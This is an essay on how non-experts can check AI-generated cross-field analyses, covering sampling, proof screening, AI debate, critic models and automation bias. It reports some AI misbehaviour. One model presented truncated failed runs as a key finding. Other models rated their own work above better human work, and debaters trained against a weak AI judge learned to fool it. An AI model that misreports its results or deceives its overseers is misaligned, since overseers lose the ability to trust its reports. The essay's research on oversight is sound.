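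Standards of evidence differ between fields in ways that matter to a checker. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries, while many biologists publish a result that chance would produce once in 20. Physicists are stricter partly because they look in many places, and each is another opportunity for a signal to appear by chance. A biologist who knew only her own field's usual standard could understand a physics paper completely and still accept a result that physicists would reject.

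Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), discusses experts who judge questions in fields where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Ballantyne points out that trespassers often lack the knowledge they would need to recognise their mistakes, and that success in their own field can make them overconfident.

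Trespassing is hard to avoid in cross-field work. Ballantyne calls a question hybridised if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. What caused the seagrass dieback is such a question, so the ecologist, the chemist and the economist would each be trespassing if they judged the whole analysis alone. Ballantyne recommends that experts be less confident outside their fields and work with people who have the skills they lack.

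Some experience does carry over to a new field, and Collins and Gary Sanders called it referred expertise in a 2007 paper. Sanders was a particle physicist who had become project manager of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. A manager who has built one large experiment knows how schedules slip and how confident teams fool themselves, even if the physics is new to her. The ecologist likewise knows how field data go wrong, so she can ask a chemist about contaminated samples and broken sensors.

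Millgram's argument is strongest against a checker who works alone. A chemist can tell the ecologist which standards of sediment chemistry apply to the few chemical claims the conclusion depends on, so she doesn't need to master them all. But the chemist may not mention a standard that seems too obvious to state, and the ecologist may not know to ask about it.

### Outsiders with a search engine

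A 2023 test gives some idea of how far a clever outsider could get by looking things up. David Rein and colleagues had specialists write GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, answered about 34% correctly. They could use the whole web except AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

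Guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means they knew 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means they knew 53%. The non-experts usually failed to recognise the correct answer even though it was always among the options, so a search engine may be of limited help to non-experts checking chemistry.

However, the questions were unusually hard for outsiders. Rein and colleagues paid the writers bonuses for questions that specialists got right and non-experts got wrong. Most claims in an ordinary report are easier to look up, so the 34% better reflects how outsiders do on a field's hardest questions than how they would do when checking a typical page.

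AI models have since overtaken the specialists. GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored experts the company had recruited on a subset of 198 questions that specialists had agreed on and most non-experts had missed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 92% on that subset in November 2025, and the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. The ecologist can now get a good answer to a chemistry exam question within seconds. She still can't check it, and her reason for believing it is the model's record on similar questions.

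### Faults that specialists found

A high score on such questions doesn't show that a model can do a specialist's job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

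GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied for the lead on the index, but when graders marked their work by hand, GPT averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude. Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to grade their own work would have hidden some of the problem.

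An earlier round in October showed the opposite mismatch. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that both models averaged 65% of what graders would require of an employee on the 11 tasks in that round. With only 11 tasks from one organisation, a few different tasks might have changed the order. But the index would have misled someone who used it to choose a model for this work in either month.

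Hong and colleagues give an example of a fault that the index can't show. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Every number in that report could have been correct, and a reader who had never run such an experiment might have found the result interesting. Someone who had run one would have suspected the limit at once. Interactional expertise might have been enough to raise the question, since a reader who had often talked to people who test models would probably have asked why a fifth of the runs returned nothing. An expert could then have checked the logs and settled the matter in minutes.

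### Choosing what the expert reads

Suppose a geochemist agrees to help the ecologist but has no time to read forty pages. The ecologist should first show her the chemical claims that the conclusion depends on and the places where work from another field relies on the chemistry. The geochemist can then judge the rest by checking a random sample of claims.

If 5% of the claims in a long report are wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen claim is right is 0.95, and the chance that $n$ such claims are all right is $0.95^n$. This falls below 5% at 59 claims:

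$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485.$$

If the geochemist checks 59 randomly chosen claims and finds no error, the ecologist can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong. The same calculation gave the number of planted errors needed to test an AI checker. A shorter report needs slightly fewer checks, such as 51 for a report with 200 claims, because each check covers a larger share of the claims.

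Checking 59 claims at ten minutes each takes almost ten hours. If the geochemist can spare only two hours, she can check 12 claims, and finding no errors in them would show only that the error rate is probably below about 22%.

If the ecologist finds one error, she can't correct it and treat the sample as clean. A plan that allows for one error needs 93 claims to support the same conclusion. If she starts with 59 and extends the sample to 93 only after finding an error, her confidence is about 92.5%, because she has given the report two chances to pass.

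The checker has to choose claims at random, because checking only the statements that the AI system marks as uncertain would miss its confident mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models answering questions about images were all overconfident on average. In one of the better cases, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The paper suggests sorting answers into groups by stated confidence, sampling at random within each group, and weighting the results by the size of the groups. This works even if the stated confidence is wrong, because the method uses it only to sort the answers.

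Choi and colleagues tried this on 8,000 questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of them correctly. When 200 checks were divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because too many went to small groups.

An AI judge could look at every claim, and the expert's time could then go into measuring how often the judge is wrong. Let $q$ be the share of claims that the judge accepts, $m$ its miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of claims that are right is then

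$$\frac{q-m}{1-f-m}.$$

If a judge accepts 80% of all claims, including 40% of the wrong ones, and rejects 5% of the right ones, then about 73% of the claims are right. But an expert has to check many claims to estimate those two error rates precisely. Even under favourable assumptions, Choi and colleagues found that correcting a judge's results this way saved human checks for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

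For example, in one of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80% of the time. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken about four times as many human checks as simply sampling the answers.

### Where sampling fails

The rule of 59 assumes that the expert recognises every error she is shown. If she misses half of them, a report in which 5% of the claims are wrong looks to her like one in which 2.5% are. That report passes a check of 59 claims about 22% of the time instead of 5%. A clean result then rules out only error rates above 10%, and she would need to check 119 claims to restore the original guarantee.

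A larger sample doesn't help catch errors that a checker always misses. The geochemist may approve every statement about statistical assumptions because they all look reasonable to her. The ecologist should therefore sort the claims by field before sampling and give each expert only the claims in that expert's field. She can check the ecology claims herself. If she wants the full guarantee for ecology, chemistry and economics separately, she needs to sample 59 claims from each, or 177 in all.

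Sampling also fails when the conclusion depends on a single claim. Suppose the report has 200 claims and the only wrong one is the constant for sulphide, on which the conclusion depends. A random sample of 59 will miss that claim about 70% of the time. The sample would then contain no errors, and the statistical conclusion would be true, since 99.5% of the claims are correct, but the verdict on the dredging rules could still be wrong. The ecologist should deliberately check the claims that the conclusion depends on, and use the random sample to judge how careful the producer was with the rest.

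### Screening work before an expert sees it

In mathematics, AI systems can produce far more attempted proofs than experts can read, and on hard problems most attempts are wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method published in October for discarding as many wrong attempts as possible before an expert sees them, while keeping almost all the right ones.

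Nie and colleagues have the opposite priorities to the ecologist. She has one report and may rely on it, so she wants a low miss rate and can tolerate false alarms. They assume that an expert will read whatever passes, so a missed error takes up some of the expert's time, whereas rejecting a correct proof may lose a discovery. They therefore cap the false-alarm rate, at 5% for example, and try to minimize the miss rate within that limit.

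If a share $p$ of the attempts is right, the expert has to read

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)\,m}{p\,(1-f)}$$

attempts for each right one she finds. With no screening and 5% of attempts right, she reads 20.

The method, called OSVerify, separates looking for errors from confirming them. An AI model first searches the whole proof for possible errors, then splits it in two and searches each half, and usually splits it once more. The model always has the full text, so that it doesn't mistake a definition missing from one part for a gap in the argument. This search produces many false alarms. In a second step, the model takes one possible error at a time and judges whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It judges each one 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one of these possible errors reaches a chosen threshold.

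Nie and colleagues found support for the most hopeful reply to Wentworth, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. When a model judged whole solutions to research problems, it rated a wrong one as more suspicious than a right one 68% of the time. When it judged specific alleged errors, it separated serious ones from the rest 90% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the gap is large.

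OSVerify was compared with asking the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof and counting the votes. The tests deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With false alarms limited to 5%, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong attempts reaching the expert by 46% on average across three sets of problems. Training the model that confirms errors raised the reduction to 57%.

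The improvement was smaller on research problems than on competition problems. The last two columns below follow from the published miss rates, assuming that 5% of attempts are right and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Screen, on research problems | Wrong attempts that pass | Attempts the expert reads per right one | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the whole proof | 64% | 13.8 | 1.5 |
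| OSVerify | 42% | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| OSVerify with training | 38% | 8.5 | 2.5 |

These screens save an expert a good deal of reading, but they help someone without an expert much less. If a producer is right 80% of the time, an answer that passes the best screen is right about 91% of the time. Nie and colleagues also chose each method's threshold using the same problems on which they tested it, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

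With stronger models, the method also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held once the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify also found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed that mistake. These results don't show how often the method misses errors, because nobody knows how many remain in the papers.

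All the tests were in mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether an error invalidates a proof. The ecologist could still divide the work the same way. An AI system could list possible errors in the chemistry, and the geochemist could decide whether each was real and whether it mattered. Checking a specific objection to the sulphide constant might take her ten minutes, compared with days for the whole analysis. But a missed survey in a stormy year might ruin the conclusion or barely affect it, and judging how much it matters requires some understanding of all three fields.

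### What an author vouches for

If the ecologist publishes the analysis, she also has to answer for it. The ICMJE, the committee of medical editors, holds people responsible for whatever a chatbot contributed, and it expanded its rules on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should carefully review and edit AI-generated content, because it can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased", and make sure quoted material is properly attributed. They should also be able to assert that the paper, including any AI-produced text and images, contains no plagiarism.

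A sole author of cross-field work can meet part of this without help. The committee's general authorship criteria require each author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone, not necessarily the author herself, properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. If a reader challenged the sulphide constant, the ecologist could take the challenge to a geochemist and publish a correction if necessary.

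Careful review is harder for someone who doesn't know the chemistry. She can edit the text for clarity and confirm that the cited papers exist, but she can't judge whether the chemistry is right, so she will often miss the errors that matter most. Plagiarism is also harder for her to catch. Software can find copied sentences, but a geochemist is more likely to notice that the system has presented a well-known chemical argument as new.

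So she can promise to answer for the whole paper, but she can't honestly imply that she has checked all of it. The promise determines who must correct a mistake and may make her more careful, but doesn't by itself make the analysis more likely to be right. She could say in the paper which parts she checked and how, and which she accepted on other evidence. That would be honest, but a journal might reasonably refuse a paper whose main conclusion depends on chemistry that no person has reviewed.

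She would do better to find a geochemist and an economist willing to check their parts. If they contribute enough to qualify as authors and accept the same accountability, she can name them as the people responsible for those parts, as the rules expect of co-authors. But none of them would automatically have checked the step from sulphide in the mud to the effect of the dredging rules, so they would need to go through it together before any of them signed.

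## Debate and AI critics as help for the judge

The ecologist may not find a geochemist and an economist who have time to help, but she can always ask a second AI system to criticise the first one's analysis of her seagrass, and let the first one reply. She would then have to decide which was right. The exchange would help her if one system showed that the other had misread a date in her own surveys, because she could check the file, but not if it ended in rival claims about sulphide.

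Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which one wins. They compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two equally strong players continue from that position to the end of the game, the novice can count the score and use the result as evidence about the move.

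The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where this holds, and they did not claim to have proved it for human judges.

### From a thousand numbers to one

One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit, say, 1,024. The right answer is 172, but an AI system called Alice gives 173. Counting the primes by hand would take the judge hours.

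Alice must first divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are 97 primes from 1 to 512 and 76 from 513 to 1,024, and the judge confirms that 97 and 76 add up to 173. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half has only 75, so he challenges that half. Alice divides it again, claiming 38 primes from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024. Bob challenges the second figure, which should be 37.

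Two correct parts can't add up to a wrong total, so one of the halves always contains Alice's error. After ten halvings a single number is left, say 1,001, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every figure Bob challenged would have been correct, and he would have lost.

The judge has only added pairs of numbers and tested one number for primality. A limit of a billion would take about 30 halvings instead of ten.

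Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a similar debate about a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a step that relies on a library written by someone else. When the coding system cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the company's machines run a different version. A human judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the program.

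The version number is less decisive than the number 1,001 was, because the library might behave identically in both versions. The reviewer would then have won with a true but irrelevant fact. The rules of the prime-counting debate guarantee that the last step decides the whole question, but in an ordinary argument this is guaranteed only if the judge can also tell that each challenge matters.

### What a judge could settle in theory

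A judge who examines a single answer can settle a question when the answer includes a certificate, such as a timetable that fits the school's exams into ten sessions. Debate also helps with the opposite claim, that no timetable works. One system says that none exists, and the other tries to produce one. If a very capable opponent fails, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. The failure is proof if the opponent would always find a timetable when one exists.

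Longer debates can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, where "reasonable" has the same meaning as for NP. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves. The judge only needs to do what a computer can do in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

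*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. The paper treats a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for instance, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, then either names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs or accepts the whole computation.

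The judge reads the number of the gate, the output Alice gave for it and its two inputs. If it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1, she loses. Picking out one gate among $s$ takes $\log_2 s$ bits, so the judge reads at most

$$\log_2(s) + 3 \text{ bits.}$$

For a million gates that is about 23 bits, and for a trillion about 43. The paper also proves that every question an efficient debate can settle needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better, because an answer that depends on every one of $n$ input bits requires at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

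### Few bits, much work

Reading 23 bits takes seconds, but that count leaves out most of the work. Alice still has to write a million values, and Bob has to search them for an error. The judge also has to know what each gate should do with its inputs. That is trivial for an AND gate, but a single step in the seagrass analysis might be the claim that a constant measured in cold mud also applies in warm mud. The judge needs only one bit to record whether that is true, but it could take a geochemist a month to find out.

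The theorems also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If a judge read each of the 23 bits correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of reading all of them correctly would be about 79%. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because a debater can learn to exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers in earlier work trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to win by fooling the judge.

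The debaters have to argue well too, and one of them has to argue for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, call this a strong assumption, since people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI system. Even two honest systems may fail to meet it. If both learned the same wrong constant for sulphide, neither will challenge it, and language models often make the same mistakes.

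Guan and colleagues offer a method that needs only one system and doesn't assume it is truthful. It applies to computations that draw on many answers from an outside source, such as a database or human judges, and whose result would stay the same if a small share of those answers changed. The system first proves that its result follows from the answers it says it received. If the result is wrong, more than that small share of the answers must be wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one. This is the reasoning behind the geochemist's 59 claims. The checker also returns the system to a saved state before each question, so its reply can't depend on the other questions. In a trial, the checker typically needed about 76 answers from the outside source, even for a computation that used 67 million.

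The seagrass analysis doesn't qualify, because changing one constant could reverse its conclusion. Debate has a related limit. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Similarly, nobody can observe how the meadows would have fared under the old dredging rules, so a debate could expose a bad argument about their fate but couldn't be settled by checking what happened.

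### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument in 100 steps. One step is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob may be certain from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, he has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise the judge sees his challenge fail, and Alice wins.

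A dishonest debater can create the obfuscated arguments problem with little effort by dividing an easy question into very hard ones. The problem arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes an earlier protocol that gives the honest side a winning strategy requiring only limited computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. For a computer program, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which gives up the main attraction of debate.

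In their own protocol, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of looking for the false one. Alice must then pick one of these claims and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way.

In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know which step is false, so she can't reliably point to a figure that is badly wrong. The conclusion needs all 100 steps. If they are independent, Bob's figures imply only about a 37% chance that they all hold, so Alice has failed to establish her claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can find suitable probabilities, and win on average against a dishonest Alice, with effort comparable to hers.

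The drawback is that Bob can also defeat an honest Alice whose correct argument has 100 steps. Lowering each step from 100% to 99% greatly reduces the probability of her conclusion, although none of Bob's figures is far off. To be sure of winning, she needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Examples are an argument from five separate lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough, and a program with many overlapping tests.

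The protocol will reject some correct claims because Alice could not find a stable argument for them with reasonable effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise judgements. The ecologist has the same reason to distrust a long chain of claims that are each 97% certain.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the July 2026 version has a new definition.

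### When people do the judging

None of these theorems shows how ordinary people perform as judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the first experiments gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

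Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one assigned answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds in which the judge could ask questions.

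The judges assessed 63.2% of the claims correctly before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference came mainly from judges with mainstream views, whom a consultant often talked out of a correct answer and a debate seldom did. Among sceptics, debate had a small advantage that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2026, with 507 people in five groups. Each person judged one claim about a little-known development in science or technology, such as supersonic airliners or "mirror" molecules. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members began with a false belief about the topic in general. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

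| Study and procedure | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate followed by a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

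Debate raised accuracy by 16 points in the main comparison. Consultancy did not raise accuracy, but it did raise people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. Another group watched a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the group's final accuracy of 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

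### What 57.6% is worth

Each question had two possible answers, so judges who guessed at random after the debate would also have improved, from 41% to about 50%. With 92 judges, a score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

The way people changed their minds is better evidence that the debate helped. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one (35%), while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer switched (11%). People switching at random would have switched equally often in both groups. With a consultant, people switched about 40% of the time whether they had started right or wrong.

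Even so, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is a weak check. If she is equally accurate about right and wrong results, her approval multiplies the odds that a result is right by 1.36. If an AI system is right 80% of the time, about 84% of the results she approves would be right. The lenient reader who lets through 60% of wrong results does slightly better. Judges with 70% accuracy, as in the COVID-19 study, would multiply the odds by 2.3, but those judges were already accurate enough before the debate to multiply them by 1.7.

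The 57.6% also depends on who took part. People who began with a correct general belief ended at 70%, while those who began with a false one rose from 20% to 44%. A group with fewer mistaken people would have scored higher and probably gained less. The questions had weaknesses too, since the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts verified them.

Counting only the most confident judgements improves accuracy somewhat. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements that people in several groups made straight after a debate. Those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident. Majority votes among groups of three judges were right 62.5% of the time. Discussing the question with one another after the debate made people more confident but no more accurate.

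Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look better than it should, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and few people would consult such an adviser. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a fairer comparison. Judges ended up right in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when the consultant was right, and in 86 of 230 (37%) when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would reach about the 70% that they reached with debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would reach 79%, although they could reach 90% by simply accepting its answers.

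AI models can also act as judges, with mixed results. On the claims Carro and colleagues used, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had better results on COVID-19 claims, where AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than the people themselves.

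Someone who wanted the right answer to one of Carro's questions would therefore have done much better to ask GPT-5.2 than to judge a debate. But their trust in that answer would rest on the model's track record. Debate is meant for cases where the judge has no such record or suspects that the system is misleading her, and experiments with 2024 or 2025 models on factual trivia can't show how well it would work in those cases.

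The hypothesis about lying and refuting also assumes that judges assess arguments on their substance. In an experiment with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that the style of argument could shift verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards one side, whether or not that side was right.

The ecologist could rely less on style by asking each system for the strongest fact against the other's case that she could check herself. A claim that the dieback began before the dredging rules changed would be ideal, because her surveys have the dates. If both systems give facts about chemistry instead, she will know what to ask the geochemist.

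### Critics that look for errors

A simpler arrangement has one answer and one critic, an AI system that lists objections to the answer. A person decides which are sound. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer, so it can be useful even when nobody has one.

In an early test, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic based on GPT-4 to review computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Paid programmers hid errors in the code. Other programmers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. The critic found substantially more of the hidden errors than these reviewers did, but it also reported more errors that did not exist.

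Critics that made more objections caught more real errors but also reported more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues could tune the critic to make more objections or fewer. When human reviewers started from the critic's list and edited it, they caught about as many errors as the critic alone, with fewer false objections. Those reviewers could read code, however, and a non-specialist who deleted the objections that looked wrong to her might delete valid ones.

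McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic found fault with an answer, a second reviewer who saw the critic's objections agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a substantial problem. Without the critic, second reviewers gave flawless-rated answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This fits the idea that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. But the two groups of answers differed because the critic had picked out the suspicious ones, and some reviewers may have accepted a false objection because it sounded right.

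A critic's false alarms also affect how much the judge can infer when it raises no objection. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong reports and 60% of right ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that a report is wrong by only 1.5, while the absence of one multiplies the odds that it is right by 4. The ecologist could learn more from such a critic's rare approvals than from its frequent objections if she had measured both rates, for example with planted errors.

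### How much help to show

Newer studies suggest that people judge more accurately when an AI gives them evidence than when it gives them a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and gave nine groups different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker judged about 60% of these correctly, and people without help judged about 69% correctly.

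People who saw only the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. When the fact-checker was right, people who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. This overreliance, accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, cancelled out the benefit.

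One group saw two opposing cases side by side, as in a single-turn debate. They did no better or worse than people without help, perhaps because they ignored both cases. Neither side could reply to the other, so the exchange could not narrow to a single point, and the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

The benefit of showing evidence did not last. As the same pool of people gained practice, their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence then made no clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Help that works for beginners may therefore make people less accurate once they have learned the task.

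Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of questions, including difficult science, long texts and conversations in which someone might be lying. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

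Almost all the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. So the explanations did not clearly help people catch the model's mistakes, which a checker needs to do.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into parts and pass the doubtful parts to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions, but made no difference in detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether somebody was lying. A critic that examines a cross-field report paragraph by paragraph might similarly overlook a fault in how the paragraphs fit together.

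### Objections to things that are not there

False criticism can be very specific. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, gave the systems only the text of each paper, yet some made confident, detailed complaints about the figures. Anyone who opens the paper can reject a complaint about an axis label that doesn't exist. A complaint that the paper used the wrong correction for salinity is just as easy to invent, but the ecologist couldn't dismiss it as quickly.

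Sound objections can also mislead her by drawing her attention away from a worse problem. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which a detailed AI critique covered a paper broadly but seemed to influence which issues the human supervisors focused on. If a critic gave the ecologist three pages on her statistics, she might never ask how the chemistry connects to the dredging.

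She could write down her own doubts before reading the critique, then ask the critic to quote the passage each objection concerns and name an observation that would settle it. Some objections will fail at once because the quoted passage doesn't exist. She can test the remaining objections about her surveys herself and leave those about sulphide to the geochemist.

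## Why people check badly or stop checking

All of these methods depend on someone using them properly. Even a good method misses many errors if the person using it skips half the steps. The ecologist, for example, could be tired and publish the seagrass analysis because the graphs look right.

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. But people also sensibly skip checks that would take more effort than they are worth.

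### When a check pays

A check is worth doing if

$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{chance the check finds it} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of the check}.$$

Suppose one report in ten contains an error that would cost 5,000 dollars, and a check finds 40% of such errors. The check is worth at most 0.1 × 0.4 × 5,000, or 200 dollars. An expert's check that finds 90% of them is worth 450 dollars, so it makes sense to pay her up to 250 dollars more than the weaker check costs. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI systems that pass work along a chain. In that model a check catches only errors in the material a system receives, so even a perfect check is worth little if most errors arise in the next step.

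The rule explains why non-specialists check less. If the ecologist read the chemistry herself, she might find one error in twenty, so a check that took her days would be worth 25 dollars. If she alone would suffer from a mistake, she would be right not to check.

A wrong verdict on dredging could close a harbour, and the boat owners would lose far more than the checker would. If she bears only a tenth of the 5,000-dollar loss, a check worth 200 dollars to everyone together is worth 20 dollars to her. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict between a worker and an institution, and finds that a small change in the worker's or the AI system's ability can make the worker abruptly stop checking.

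Suppose a worker bears a tenth of the loss from errors, and checking a report takes 19 dollars' worth of his time. When 10% of reports are wrong, the check is worth 20 dollars to him, so he does it. The errors he misses cost everyone combined an average of 300 dollars per report. If the AI system improves and only 9% of reports are wrong, the check is worth 18 dollars to him, so he stops checking. Errors then cost an average of 450 dollars per report, so the better system has led to larger losses.

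The rule also assumes that the checker knows how often the system is wrong. Someone who never checks can't find this out, so occasional random checks help to estimate the error rate as well as catch errors.

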